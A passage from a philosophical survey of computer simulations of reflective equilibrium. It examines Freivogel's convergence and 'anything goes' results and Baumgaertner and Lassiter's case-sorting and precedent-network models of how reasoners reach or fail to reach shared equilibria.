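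Part of the increase comes from reasoners resolving their own inconsistencies. Freivogel points out that a reasoner whose initial commitments are inconsistent is automatically incompatible with everyone, which is one reason the starting figure is so low. Full equilibrium states are always consistent, so reflection removes this obstacle even if it brings nobody closer to anyone else. That is a benefit of the method, but critics such as Singer and Brandt were worried about people whose views are already consistent. A test of their worry would count only pairs in which both reasoners start with consistent commitments, but the published totals combine these pairs with the rest.

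Freivogel grouped the pairs by their initial similarity and compared each group's median similarity at the start and the end. In most groups, the median rose slightly, and the increase was statistically significant. The increase was somewhat larger for pairs that began far apart, but pairs that began closer together still tended to finish closer together.

The average gain is small. With seven sentences, the penalties can total 14 points, so a rise of 0.11 in similarity removes about 1.5 points. That is less than the two points that turning a single contradiction into agreement would remove.

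The final average of 0.57 is not high either. Two people who each accept a third of the sentences, reject a third and are silent on the rest, all at random, would have an average similarity of 0.56. (They would contradict each other on two ninths of the sentences, and only one of them would take a side on another four ninths.) On average, the pairs in Freivogel's ensemble started below this random level and ended at about it. The average could rise by a similar amount if reflection simply scattered reasoners across the available positions. But Freivogel found that reasoners who started with similar positions ended closer together than those who started with dissimilar ones, which scattering would not produce. His group-by-group comparison is therefore better evidence of convergence than the overall average.

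Freivogel argues that if the critics were right, we would expect final similarity to be lower than initial similarity. That may be true of critics who think that reflection increases disagreement. But Brandt's complaint about reshuffled prejudices suggests that people end up about as far apart as they began, and a slight increase in similarity is only a modest departure from that. Freivogel also asks how much agreement would be enough and notes that the critics haven't said.

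### Why systematic theories can unite or divide

Freivogel attributes the increase in agreement to systematicity. Reasoners prefer theories with few principles that entail a lot, and most theories in a pool aren't like this. With fewer eligible theories, reasoners have fewer ways to contradict each other. In additional runs, the share of compatible endpoints was larger when systematicity had a high weight than when it had a low one. He thinks critics of reflective equilibrium often overlook this demand for systematic theories.

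The trolley pool shows how it can work. Suppose a second reasoner starts from {s1, ¬s2, s3}, so she agrees with A about the judge and the bridge but not about the switch. Both adopt the single principle s4, which entails all three of the second reasoner's judgments and two of A's. A then changes her mind about the switch, and they finish with identical commitments, so their similarity rises from 0.75 to 1.

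The same principle can turn compatible reasoners against each other. Let reasoner C start from {s1, s3} and reasoner D from {s2}. C has judgments about the judge and the bridge, while D has one about the switch. Their commitments are compatible, and A in fact started with all three. Under Freivogel's weights, C compares these theories, among others:

| Theory | Z for C at the first choice |
|---|---|
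| {s4} | 0.9876 |
| {s1} | 0.9656 |
| {s1, s3} | 0.9125 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | 0.9001 |

C adopts s4 and then accepts everything it entails, including that the bystander must not turn the switch. D keeps s2 as her only principle and accepts ¬s4, which follows from it. They now contradict each other about the switch and s4. The only theory in the pool that entails all their initial judgments is {s1, s2, s3}, but both find it unattractive because it has three principles.

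Freivogel gives this explanation for the 17% of compatible pairs that became incompatible. If every theory that covers both reasoners' initial commitments is very unsystematic, each reasoner chooses a better one, and the two chosen theories may contradict each other. If they do, the reasoners' commitments also come to contradict each other when they are adjusted to fit the theories.

Neither C nor D gives up any of her initial beliefs, and both finish with a Z of 1. They disagree only because each has extended her views to questions on which she was silent, which the model rewards. Their disagreement arose through reflection, whereas the old objection was that the method leaves initial disagreements in place. Whether the demand for systematic theories unites or divides reasoners depends on whether the few good theories in the pool are compatible, and the demand itself can't ensure that they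 are.

### Every possible starting point

The second ensemble tests the charge that "anything goes". Critics who make this charge have in mind people with wildly different convictions, so Freivogel made the group as diverse as possible. Seven sentences allow 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting positions, and he started a reasoner from each position in each of 30 random structures, 65,580 starts in all. The weights were the same as before.

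He first tested de Maagt's version of the charge, that there may be as many endpoints as starting points. In the median structure, 870 starts led to a full equilibrium state (600 to 1,024 in the middle half of the structures). The median number of different endpoints was only 22 (20 to 24 in the middle half). In one structure that Freivogel shows in detail, 1,143 starts lead to 22 endpoints. Half of these endpoints attract 23 starts or fewer each, while the most popular quarter attract about 58 or more each.

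This is strong evidence against de Maagt's worry, at least within the model. Reflection reduces hundreds of positions to about two dozen, and the small variation suggests that the result doesn't depend on an unusual structure. However, the comparison leaves out the starts that never reach full equilibrium, about 60% in a typical structure. The reasoners who begin from these starts also stop somewhere, so the number of positions where reflection ends is probably larger than 22.

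The other version of the charge is that for every belief one equilibrium supports, another equilibrium supports its denial. Freivogel collected all the full equilibrium endpoints of each structure and checked whether each of the seven sentences appeared in at least one of them, and its negation in at least one other. In all 30 structures, every sentence and every negation did. So anything does go at the level of individual sentences, since for each sentence in the pool, one reasoner can accept it in full equilibrium and another can reject it.

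Freivogel obtained this result by simulation, but most of it follows directly from the formulas. A reasoner can start with any sentence that is consistent with the arguments of the structure, together with everything that sentence entails. If she adopts the sentence as her only principle, the theory matches her commitments exactly, so account is 1. Systematicity is 1, as for every one-principle theory, and faithfulness is 1 because she has changed nothing. Her Z is therefore 1, so no other state can be better, and she stops where she started. In his dissertation, Freivogel notes that such perfect states are optimal under any weights. Since the second ensemble includes every possible start, it includes one of this kind for each sentence and each negation.

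The person who is convinced that killing at random is morally required can also keep her conviction in the model, for the same reason. If it is consistent and she accepts what follows from it, reflection gives her no reason to change. Kelly and McGrath predicted this about the informal method, and the model gives the same result.

The same reasoning accounts for 14 of the 22 endpoints in a typical structure. Seven sentences and their negations provide 14 possible one-principle theories, and each has its own endpoint unless two of them entail each other. These endpoints exist whatever arguments the structure contains. The model eliminates nearly all positions that need several principles, but it never eliminates a position that consists of one consistent sentence and its consequences, however little the sentence explains. Freivogel acknowledges this weakness of the systematicity formula in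 the dissertation. He mentions a separate comparison with formulas that reward a single principle for entailing more, and says it did not give sufficient reason to abandon the original. Such a formula might still reduce the number of endpoints, since a verdict on a single case would no longer get a perfect score.

### Freivogel's reply

Freivogel concludes that the threat of "anything goes" can be kept at bay, despite the result for individual sentences. He gives two reasons.

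The first is that opposite verdicts come from reasoners in different epistemic situations. An epistemic situation consists of a dialectical structure, a set of initial commitments and a choice of weights, and he proposes that philosophers should always report an equilibrium relative to one. To see how much freedom a single situation allows, he looked for starting points that leave every question open, meaning that their endpoints together contain every sentence in the pool and every negation. He found such a starting point in 8 of 30,879 simulations, or about 0.03%.

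However, this test is very hard for the critic to meet. A start with only one endpoint can't meet it, because no endpoint contains both a sentence and its negation, and most starts that reach full equilibrium have only one. A start with several endpoints meets it only if they give contradictory answers to all seven questions. The reasoner whom Beisbart and colleagues started with sentences 3 to 7 would not count, even though her two possible endpoints have rival principles and contradict each other on four of the seven sentences. Critics who worry about arbitrary outcomes would want to know how often one start leads to opposite answers on at least one question, and that figure must be higher than 0.03%.

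The appeal to epistemic situations faces a further difficulty. Within each of the 30 structures, all the reasoners have the same arguments and weights, so their situations differ only in their initial commitments. The appeal therefore amounts to saying that the reasoners end up disagreeing because they started with different commitments, which was the critics' original complaint. Freivogel can answer that each reasoner is justified relative to her own starting point, which is the pluralist view of justification he goes on to defend. That answer won't satisfy a critic who expected the method to settle what is right.

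His second reason is that real reflection can continue after the program stops. Following T. M. Scanlon and Tersman, he argues that people who reach drastically different equilibria should take their disagreement into account. It gives them grounds to suspect that not all of them are really in equilibrium, and they may therefore revise their views again. This plausibly describes how thoughtful people behave, but his simulations provide no evidence for it, because his reasoners work alone. Freivogel leaves open whether reasoners who could respond to one another would move towards consensus or polarize.

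## Ten reasoners who take one case at a time: Baumgaertner and Lassiter's first model

Freivogel's reasoners survey their whole subject at every step, but people who work through thought experiments usually start with a principle, hear a new case, and decide whether the principle still holds. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated this case-by-case reflection. They let ten reasoners sort cases independently and counted how many different equilibria the group reached.

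### Cases, rules and intuitions

A case in this model is a list of yes/no features. Baumgaertner and Lassiter give the example of stories about whether Emma knows that she has a diamond in her pocket. In one version, a thief tries to steal the diamond and fails. In another, he succeeds, but someone else slips a diamond into her pocket shortly afterwards. Each detail is a feature that a story has (Y) or lacks (N), so four features give 16 possible cases, such as YYYN. The simulations use five features, which give 32 cases, but the examples below use four to make them easier to check by hand.

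The distance between two cases is the share of features on which they differ. YYYN and YYNY differ on two of four, so their distance is 0.5.

A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. The central case is a paradigm of something, such as knowledge, and the tolerance is how far a case can be from it and still fall under the rule. The rule (YYYY, 0.25) covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it on one feature. When cases have five features, tolerances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 cover 6, 16, 26 and 31 of the 32 cases.

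Some cases also carry an intuition, which is a label marking the case as one to accept or one to reject. Each reasoner starts with a rule, and the model includes no account of where she got it. The rule serves as her theory, and the intuitions are the closest thing she has to initial commitments.

### Sorting, and four ways to handle a conflict

The reasoner takes an unclassified case and compares it with her rule. If she has no intuition about the case, she accepts it when the rule covers it and rejects it otherwise. If she has an intuition and it agrees with the rule, she classifies the case that way. If her intuition and the rule disagree, she has to resolve the conflict.

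Suppose her rule is (YYYN, 0.25) and she meets NYYY with an intuition to accept it. The case differs from her central case on the first and last features, so its distance is 0.5 and the rule excludes it. She has four options:

- **Change the rule.** She moves the central case, altering as few features as possible, until the rule covers NYYY.
- **Change the tolerance.** She raises it just enough to cover NYYY, here to 0.5. Her rule then covers 11 of the 16 cases instead of 5.
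- **Drop the intuition.** She removes the label and follows the rule, which rejects NYYY.
- **Postpone.** She sets the case aside and sorts others first. When she returns to it the label is gone, and the rule decides.

Under the first two options, the new center or tolerance must still cover every case she has already accepted and exclude every case she has already rejected. If no such change fits her intuition about the current case, she postpones the case and loses the intuition.

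Reasoners differ in which option they prefer. A rule-changer with a disposition of 94% moves the central case in 94% of conflicts and uses each of the other three options in 2%. Tolerance-changers prefer to adjust the tolerance. "Randos", as Baumgaertner and Lassiter call them, pick an option at random.

### Why everyone reaches an equilibrium, and how many there are

A reasoner is in equilibrium when she has classified every case and her rule covers all the cases she accepts and none that she rejects. She considers a case at most twice, because it has no label the second time and the rule can then settle it. Later changes to the rule can't disturb her verdicts. She therefore always reaches equilibrium, and with 32 cases she does so after at most 64 looks. Baumgaertner and Lassiter removed the labels deliberately, since a reasoner who held on to intuitions that no rule can satisfy together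 might keep reclassifying cases forever.

They call this result intrapersonal convergence, but it is weaker than what Kelly and McGrath meant by the term, because the reasoner might reach a different equilibrium if she started again. Baumgaertner and Lassiter claim that individuals can each have a unique equilibrium without sharing the same one, even if they have the same starting point. That is impossible in Kelly and McGrath's sense of "unique".

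The number of possible equilibria follows from the form of the rules. With n features there are 2ⁿ cases, and any of them can be the center. The distance between two cases can take n + 1 values, from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 1 covers every case whatever the center is, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter treat a tolerance of 0 as covering none. (By their own definition it should still cover the central case, which would add 2ⁿ more equilibria.) That leaves n − 1 tolerances for each center. No two of these rules cover exactly the same cases, so the number of non-trivial equilibria is

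(n − 1) · 2ⁿ

For four features this gives 3 × 16 = 48, and for five it gives 4 × 32 = 128. If all 128 were equally likely, two reasoners would reach the same one by chance about 0.8% of the time. Ten reasoners who each picked an equilibrium at random would end up with about 9.7 different ones on average, which is a benchmark for the results.

### One conflict that separates two reasoners

Suppose two rule-changers, E and F, both hold (YYYN, 0.25), and the first case each considers is NYYY, with an intuition to accept it. They can cover NYYY by changing just one feature of the center, but the new center could be either NYYN or YYYY, and nothing in the method favors either. E picks NYYN and F picks YYYY.

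| Rule | Cases it covers |
|---|---|
| Shared old rule (YYYN, 0.25) | YYYN, YYYY, YYNN, YNYN, NYYN |
| E's new rule (NYYN, 0.25) | NYYN, YYYN, NNYN, NYNN, NYYY |
| F's new rule (YYYY, 0.25) | YYYY, NYYY, YNYY, YYNY, YYYN |

The new rules agree on NYYY, as they must, and on YYYN. They disagree on six of the other cases.

Next, both women consider YYYY, about which neither has an intuition. E's rule excludes it, so she rejects it, while F accepts it. They can no longer reach the same equilibrium, because neither may reverse a verdict. E is left with the 7 of the 48 non-trivial rules that accept NYYY and reject YYYY, while F can still use the 24 that accept both. Any of the six disputed cases among the 15 then remaining would have separated them in the same way if it had come next and neither had an intuition about it.

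A choice point is a step where the method permits more than one revision, such as E and F's first conflict. In some runs, Baumgaertner and Lassiter limited the choice at these points by giving all the reasoners the same ranking of features. The reasoners then changed less important features first. If features further to the left had ranked higher, E and F would both have changed the last feature and adopted (YYYY, 0.25).

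The order of cases can still divide them. Suppose both women, E and F, have this ranking and start with the same old rule, and they also face the case YYNN, about which neither has an intuition. E considers NYYY first, moves her center to YYYY to accept it, and then rejects YYNN because it is too far away. F considers YYNN first and accepts it under the old rule. When she reaches NYYY, she can't find a center within one feature of both cases, because they differ on three. She postpones NYYY, loses her intuition about it and, if nothing else has changed her rule by then, rejects it. This is the order effect that Bonevac described: E and F reach opposite verdicts on both cases, even though they started with the same rule and intuitions and resolve conflicts in the same way.

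Small differences in disposition also add up over repeated conflicts. Suppose ten rule-changers have a disposition of 94% and share everything else. The chance that all ten use their preferred option at a given conflict is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. The chance that all ten do so at five conflicts in a row is about 5%. With a disposition of 98%, the figures are 82% and 36%. These figures show how quickly members of a nearly uniform group start making different choices. They are not the chances of agreement, because a departure from the preferred option won't always change the endpoint.

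### What the experiments varied

Baumgaertner and Lassiter used ten reasoners per run and varied eight settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Preferred way of handling conflicts | Change the rule, change the tolerance, or choose at random |
| Strength of that disposition | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 or 100% |
| Initial tolerance | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 |
| Share of cases that carry an intuition | 2, 4, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 100% |
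| Same central case for all at the start | Yes or no |
| Same order of cases for all | Yes or no |
| Shared ranking of features | Yes or no |
| Intuitions follow a necessary condition | Yes or no |

No group consisted mainly of reasoners who drop intuitions or postpone cases. Such groups would behave predictably, because someone who always drops or postpones never changes her rule. Ten reasoners of this kind would agree exactly when they started with the same rule.

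To check the model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter looked at whether reasoners accept pairs of opposite cases, which differ on every feature. With five features, a rule can cover such a pair only if the tolerance is 0.6 or more. Reasoners who started with a tolerance that high often accepted opposite cases, but did so less often when more cases carried intuitions. Those who started at 0.2 or 0.4 did so slightly more often with additional intuitions. So intuitions can make a permissive reasoner's verdicts more coherent, but they did not make reasoners more alike.

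### How many equilibria the group reached

When the reasoners started with different rules and shared little else, the group reached nearly ten different equilibria on average, about as many as random picks would give. Averaged over the other settings, the best results from different starting rules were worse than the worst from a shared rule. This is unsurprising, because in the sorting procedure a reasoner changes her rule only when an intuition conflicts with it. If reasoners have intuitions about only a few cases, most keep the rule they started with.

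Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore concentrated on groups with a shared starting rule. Members of these groups agreed completely at the start but often diverged during the simulations. In all the results, divergence grew with the share of cases that carried intuitions, because each intuition can create a conflict that reasoners may resolve differently. A shared ranking of features reduced divergence only slightly.

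Tolerance-changers ended with fewer equilibria than rule-changers, partly because a group that starts from one center and adjusts only the tolerance can reach just four non-trivial equilibria, whereas rule-changers can move the center in five directions at every step. The advantage also depends on the shared center, because two reasoners who change only their tolerance can't reach the same non-trivial equilibrium if their centers differ.

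The strategy also has a drawback. A tolerance-changer who starts with a low tolerance and then meets several cases in a row that she intuitively rejects may lower it until she accepts nothing, not even a case identical to her own paradigm. For example, a reasoner with the rule (YYYYY, 0.2) has to lower her tolerance to 0 if the first case she meets is YYYYN and she intuitively rejects it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare the outcome to a Platonic view on which no actual thing ever matches its Form. A group can reach agreement this way, but the agreement is undesirable.

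Rule-changers did about as well as randos until half of the cases carried intuitions. Beyond that point they diverged less than randos did.

Agreement was common only when the reasoners shared the same starting rule, dispositions, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Under those conditions, rule-changers and tolerance-changers often agreed, and randos agreed least. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would meet all these conditions and also have the same intuitions. The agreement is also weaker evidence for reflection than it may seem, because ten reasoners who share so much are nearly copies of one program, and at a disposition of 100% little could separate them.

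### When intuitions follow a pattern

In most of these runs the intuitions were random. But people may agree because their intuitions have a pattern. For instance, everyone may sense that a belief must be true to count as knowledge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested this by building in a necessary condition. Only cases ending in Y could have an intuition to accept attached to them, and only cases ending in N an intuition to reject.

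This reduced the number of equilibria when the reasoners had intuitions about 2% of the cases, but not when they had intuitions about more than 10%. Adding a second necessary feature didn't change this result. If the pool contains each of the 32 possible cases once, 2% is less than one case and 10% is about three, so the benefit appeared only when the reasoners had almost no intuitions to reconcile.

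Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that a growing number of intuitions acts as noise and drowns out the signal of the necessary condition. Another possible explanation is the form of the rules. No combination of center and tolerance covers all the cases that end in Y and no others. If a reasoner had intuitions about all 32 cases, accepting those that end in Y and rejecting the rest, the best possible rule (any center ending in Y, with a tolerance of 0.4) would match 22 of them. She would have to give up at least ten intuitions because the model's language can't express the simple principle that fits them all, "accept the case if its last feature is Y".

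### Were they close?

A count of equilibria doesn't distinguish rules that nearly match from rules that differ completely, so an appendix to the paper examines how far apart the final rules were. Two rules overlap substantially, in the appendix's sense, if they have the same tolerance and their centers differ on no more than two of the five features. (The printed definition also requires the same center, which would make the condition about differing centers pointless.) More than half the time, the rules did not overlap even in this sense. Sharing a starting rule increased overlap more than sharing an order of cases, and sharing both increased it most.

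The distances also did not cluster near agreement, so Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that the reasoners who failed to agree did not come close. In a majority of the runs where reasoners saw the cases in the same order but started with different rules, the two most distant centers had only one feature in common.

However, this part of the check measures only the two reasoners in each group who are furthest apart, so a group would count as widely spread even if nine agreed and only the tenth stood far off. The appendix also compares the reasoners' rules but not their verdicts, which can agree more or less than the rules do. Two rules with a tolerance of 0.2 accept six cases each, so even if they accept none of the same cases, they both reject 20 of the 32. Conversely, two such rules whose centers differ on two features count as substantially overlapping, but they share only two of the six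 cases that each accepts.

### Is failure in a favorable model informative?

Baumgaertner and Lassiter admit that their model is unrealistic, but they chose simplifications that help the method succeed. Their reasoners never misapply a rule, need to balance only one rule against the cases, and can't get stuck. Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare the model to a physicist's model of a pendulum without air resistance. The physicist knows that a real pendulum will swing less far than the model predicts. Similarly, they argue that if agreement is hard to reach in their model, it should be harder for real people. In a footnote, they allow that something about messy conditions might promote convergence instead.

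The simplifications help each reasoner reach an equilibrium, but they may not help different reasoners reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect a trade-off between the two. A method that lets people hold out indefinitely risks never bringing them to an equilibrium, while one that guarantees each person an equilibrium makes it harder for them to reach the same one. If there is such a trade-off, the assumptions that ensure individual success may cause some of the collective failure, and the comparison with the pendulum no longer holds.

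The ban on reopening settled cases is the clearest example. F gave up an intuition about NYYY to protect her verdict on YYNN, which she had accepted only because her rule happened to cover that case, not because she had any intuition about it. Reflective equilibrium as Goodman and Rawls describe it would let her go back and reject YYNN. Reasoners who could reopen cases might undo the effects of the order in which they happened to meet the early ones. They might also go round in circles, which is why the model bans it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't object to adding a procedure for reopening cases, but they didn't run one, so their results don't show how much of the divergence would remain.

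The restriction to a single rule probably has two opposing effects on agreement. It keeps the number of possible endpoints small, which makes a chance match more likely, but it also creates conflicts that a richer set of principles would avoid. There are 2³², or more than four billion, ways to attach an intuition to each of 32 cases, and the model's rules, including the two trivial ones, can reproduce 130 of them. So when intuitions are random and numerous, a rule almost never fits them all, and each reasoner's choices determine which ones she loses. The finding that more intuitions bring more divergence may depend heavily on this restriction, because people who shared a full set of intuitions, and had principles flexible enough to fit them, would have no conflicts to resolve differently.

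Finally, these reasoners have no standard for comparing rules. Freivogel attributes the increased agreement in his simulations to a preference for systematic theories, which these reasoners lack. A reward for simplicity would barely distinguish between rules here, because every rule consists of one center and one tolerance. A standard that favored the rule preserving the most intuitions could matter more. If each reasoner applied it after sorting the cases, ten reasoners with the same intuitions would find the same rule, except in a tie, whatever order they had followed. Beisbart and Brun's ideal reasoner, who tries every order of revision, would do something similar.

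Baumgaertner and Lassiter can reply that real inquirers cannot do this. New cases keep turning up, nobody can survey them all, and a model of limited people should have limited reasoners. That is a fair defense of the piecemeal procedure, but it means that the divergence may come from limited search and not from the standards that an equilibrium has to meet.

The model still shows that people who begin with the same rule and the same intuitions can end up disagreeing, even if they carry out their reflection perfectly. Kelly and McGrath had considered whether reasoners who started only from justified judgments might converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter model such reasoners as a group with the same principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases, and find that even this group can split. They suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members influence one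 another while they are still making up their minds.

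## Seven reasoners who hear each other's verdicts: the precedent model

Baumgaertner and Lassiter followed up this suspicion by letting reasoners influence one another. In *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* (2024), seven reasoners sort cases much as before, but each announces her verdicts to her neighbors, who may take them into account if they haven't yet decided the same case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter call such a verdict a precedent, after judges' practice of trying to rule consistently with earlier decisions. They see something similar in philosophy, where an instructor who presents an example often mentions which analysis most people accept, and students may then adjust their intuitions or principles.

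The reasoners do only part of what reflective equilibrium requires. They keep their intuitions as far as possible and look for a rule that accounts for them. The "rest stop" of the title is the point where each reasoner has found a rule that fits all her verdicts, before any further round of reflection.

Cases are again strings of five yes/no features, written here as 1 and 0. Every rule has a tolerance of 0.2, so it covers its central case and the five cases that differ from it on one feature. A reasoner can change only the central case of its rule, which leaves 32 possible rules. Each reasoner starts with one of these at random. This is a difficult starting point for agreement, since groups with different starting rules hardly ever agreed in the first model.

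### What a reasoner does with a precedent

A reasoner ignores a precedent if she has already classified the case. Otherwise she compares the precedent with her intuition and her rule. The precedent may be to accept or reject the case, she may have an intuition to accept it, an intuition to reject it, or no intuition, and her rule may cover or exclude it. The paper lists an outcome for each of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.

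Take a reasoner G whose rule has the center 01110. Five of the twelve combinations look like this for her:

| Case | G's intuition | G's rule | Neighbor's verdict | What G tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11101 | Accept | Excludes it | Accept | Change her rule |
| 11101 | Accept | Excludes it | Reject | Suppress her intuition |
| 11110 | Accept | Covers it | Reject | Nothing |
| 11111 | None | Excludes it | Accept | Change her rule |
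| 11111 | None | Excludes it | Reject | Nothing |

G's intuition about 11101 conflicts with her rule, so she uses the neighbor's verdict to decide between them. Her intuition and her rule agree about 11110, so she disregards the neighbor's verdict there.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter call this soft precedent and say it mainly breaks ties. But G has no intuition about case 11111, so there is no tie, and a neighbor's verdict can still influence her if it conflicts with her rule. In many of the experiments, reasoners have no intuition about most cases, so this effect probably accounts for much of their influence on one another.

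Precedent is also limited in other ways. The first model's limits on rule changes still apply, so G can't adopt a center that conflicts with her earlier verdicts. When she hears about a case, she returns it to her list and classifies it only when she gets to it. A neighbor can never give her an intuition she lacked, but can make her lose one. When G suppresses her intuition about 11101, the case's label changes to "no intuition", and from then on only her rule counts for that case.

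### One round, and four networks

In each round, the program picks a random reasoner who still has cases to sort. She takes a case from her list and accepts, rejects or postpones it using the first model's procedure. If she accepts or rejects it, she announces the verdict, and each neighbor who hasn't classified the case responds as described above. Precedents never undo a verdict, so everyone eventually finishes.

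Baumgaertner and Lassiter compared four networks, which differ in who hears whom:

| Network | Neighbors per reasoner | Steps between the two most distant reasoners | Precedents each reasoner weighs per run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | No connection | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| 4-regular | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Complete | 6 | 1 | 96 |

The last column follows from the rules of the model. Of any two neighbors, the one who classifies a case first can influence the other, but ignores the other's later verdict. Each link therefore accounts for 32 precedents that a reasoner weighs, one per case. In the complete network, a reasoner hears an average of three verdicts on a case before she decides it herself. The empty network is a control, because its members reflect alone.

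### A rule for the group to find

In the first model, most intuitions were random, and almost no rule could fit them all. In this model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose intuitions that fit exactly one rule, the one centered on 11111, and didn't tell the reasoners which rule it was. This excluded cases like the dolphin, which resembles a typical fish but isn't one, because a rule based on resemblance to a typical case would misclassify them.

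Three intuitions are enough to determine the rule: accept 11110, accept 11101 and reject 11100. A rule that covers 11110 must have a center within one feature of it, which leaves six candidates:

11110, 01110, 10110, 11010, 11100, 11111

A rule that covers 11101 must have one of these centers:

11101, 01101, 10101, 11001, 11100, 11111

Only 11100 and 11111 are on both lists. A rule centered on 11100 would cover 11100 itself, contradicting the third intuition, so 11111 is the only center left.

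Baumgaertner and Lassiter call these three intuitions the bare seeding. In the maximum seeding, all 32 cases carry an intuition: accept the six that the correct rule covers and reject the other 26. (As printed, the description accepts only the five cases that differ from 11111 on one feature and rejects 11111 itself. This is presumably a slip, since a rule covers its own center.)

They also varied how many copies of the seeding the group received, from one to seven, and called this the saturation. Every reasoner has the complete set when there are seven copies, and the program distributes the intuitions at random when there are fewer. A single copy of the bare seeding leaves at least four of the seven reasoners with no intuitions. The reasoners begin with identical commitments, as the paper's abstract describes, only at a saturation of seven. At lower levels they have intuitions about different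 cases, although these never contradict each other.

### Why three intuitions may not be enough

Someone who looked at all three bare intuitions before deciding any case could work out the correct rule by elimination, but the simulated reasoners decide one case at a time and can't take a verdict back.

Suppose G has all three intuitions but no neighbors. Her rule, centered on 01110, differs from the correct rule on eight cases. It wrongly covers 01110, 00110, 01010 and 01100, and wrongly excludes 11111, 10111, 11011 and 11101. She has an intuition about only one of them, 11101. If she meets any of the other seven first, she classifies it by her own rule, gets it wrong and can no longer reach 11111. If the cases come in random order, her chance of finding the correct rule is therefore at most one in eight. Even if 11101 comes first, she may have to choose among three equally close centers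 that cover it, 11100, 11111 and 01101.

Under maximum seeding with a saturation of seven, G always ends with the correct center, 11111. She has a correct intuition about every case she meets. If her rule conflicts with one, she can always find a center that fits the new case and all her earlier verdicts, because 11111 does. She therefore never has to postpone a case or lose an intuition, and once she has sorted all 32 cases, only 11111 fits. The same is true of the other six reasoners, whether or not they hear from her.

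So 29 of the 32 intuitions are redundant for a reasoner who can survey everything, but they protect one who can't.

### How often the group succeeded

For each run, Baumgaertner and Lassiter took the rule that the most reasoners ended with and checked whether it was correct. They compared this to a plurality vote among the seven.

Under bare seeding, the largest group that found the correct rule averaged 1.66 members (standard deviation 0.84), which means that one or two people usually found it. If seven people each picked one of the 32 rules at random, the largest group picking the same rule would average about 1.5 members, so 1.66 is barely more agreement than chance would produce.

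When the largest group has only one member, all seven reasoners hold different rules, and a vote would end in a seven-way tie. It is hard to say that the seven as a group have found the correct rule, even though one of them has.

Under maximum seeding, an average of 4.16 of the seven reasoners held the correct rule in successful runs, a narrow majority. The standard deviation was high, at 2.07, which suggests that the correct rule fell short of a majority in many successful runs and was held by nearly everyone in others.

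The effect of the network depended on how many intuitions the group had. Under bare seeding, connection made a large difference when saturation was high. As the number of copies fell, success became rarer in every network, and the complete network's advantage over the empty one shrank. This makes sense because a neighbor's verdict helps only if some intuition has steered her towards the correct rule. When hardly anyone has intuitions, the reasoners mostly tell each other what their random starting rules imply.

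Maximum seeding produced a different pattern. At a saturation of seven, the largest group always found the correct rule and the network made almost no difference, as one would expect when each reasoner can succeed alone. The network began to matter when saturation fell below six. The gain was greatest at a saturation of three or four, where each reasoner lacked many intuitions that others had, and the biggest improvement came from replacing the empty network with the ring. At a saturation of one, the complete network succeeded about 1.2 times as often as the empty one.

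More connections between reasoners therefore improved the group's chances of success, but guaranteed it only when the intuitions alone already did. A complete network with seven copies of the bare seeding did about as well as one with two copies of the maximum seeding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against making much of this similarity, because the two groups have different kinds of information. The first has 21 intuitions, the same three repeated seven times, while the second has 64, two for every case.

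These figures measure success at finding a planted rule, not agreement. A run counts as a failure if all seven reasoners agree on 01111, but it can count as a success if one finds 11111 and the other six disagree among themselves. The first model's results are counts of the equilibria a group reached, so they can't be compared directly with these. The safest comparison is within the second study, between the empty network and the other networks.

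### Information and choice points

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that hearing more verdicts has two opposed effects. It spreads information, which brings reasoners closer together. But each verdict can also prompt a reasoner to change a rule, and when several changes are equally small, different reasoners may choose different ones. Reasoners with more connections face more of these choices, so they have more chances to diverge.

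G's response to a verdict on 11111 shows both effects. Suppose a neighbor accepts this case before G has classified anything. G's rule, centered on 01110, excludes it, so she has to move her center by one feature, to either 11110 or 01111. Both are closer to the correct rule than her old center was. Another reasoner who started from 01110 and heard the same correct verdict might choose the other center, and the two would then hold different rules.

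A neighbor can also mislead G. If she hears that someone has rejected 11101, she suppresses the only intuition that could have corrected her rule. But the neighbor may have had no intuition about 11101 and rejected it only because of a random starting rule.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter offer the two effects as a possible explanation but didn't test them separately. A test could give all reasoners the same ranking of features, as in some runs of the first model, so that they would respond alike to the same precedent. If divergence in the complete network then fell sharply, choice points would be responsible for much of it. The shared ranking helped only slightly in the first model, but reasoners there heard no precedents, so it had fewer choices to settle.

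### Who spoke first

The drawback of agreement by precedent, according to Baumgaertner and Lassiter, is that the result depends on historical accident. Biologists decided that dolphins are mammals and not fish, but we can imagine a history in which swimming in the sea became the decisive feature. Similarly, a connected group is more likely to settle on a single rule, but from the same starting point it might have settled on a different one.

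For example, reasoner G's center is 01110 and her neighbor H's is 01010. Neither has classified anything yet, and neither has an intuition about case 01100, which G's rule covers but H's excludes.

If G considers the case first, she accepts it. H then has to move her center to 01110 or 01000, and if she chooses 01110, they both hold G's rule. If H considers the case first, she rejects it. G then has to exclude it by moving her center to 11110, 00110, 01010 or 01111, and if she chooses 01010, they both hold H's rule.

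The order also affects whether they can find the correct rule, which rejects 01100. If G speaks first, she gives the wrong verdict and can never reach 11111. If H speaks first, she gives the right verdict, and two of G's four options then bring G closer to 11111. The quality of their reasoning is the same in both histories, and only the program's choice of first speaker differs.

An isolated reasoner's endpoint also depends on accidents of order and tie-breaking, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's 2023 model showed. Precedent lets one person's history affect everyone else's. It mainly adds the possibility that a whole group shares the same accidental result, leaving nobody to disagree with it.

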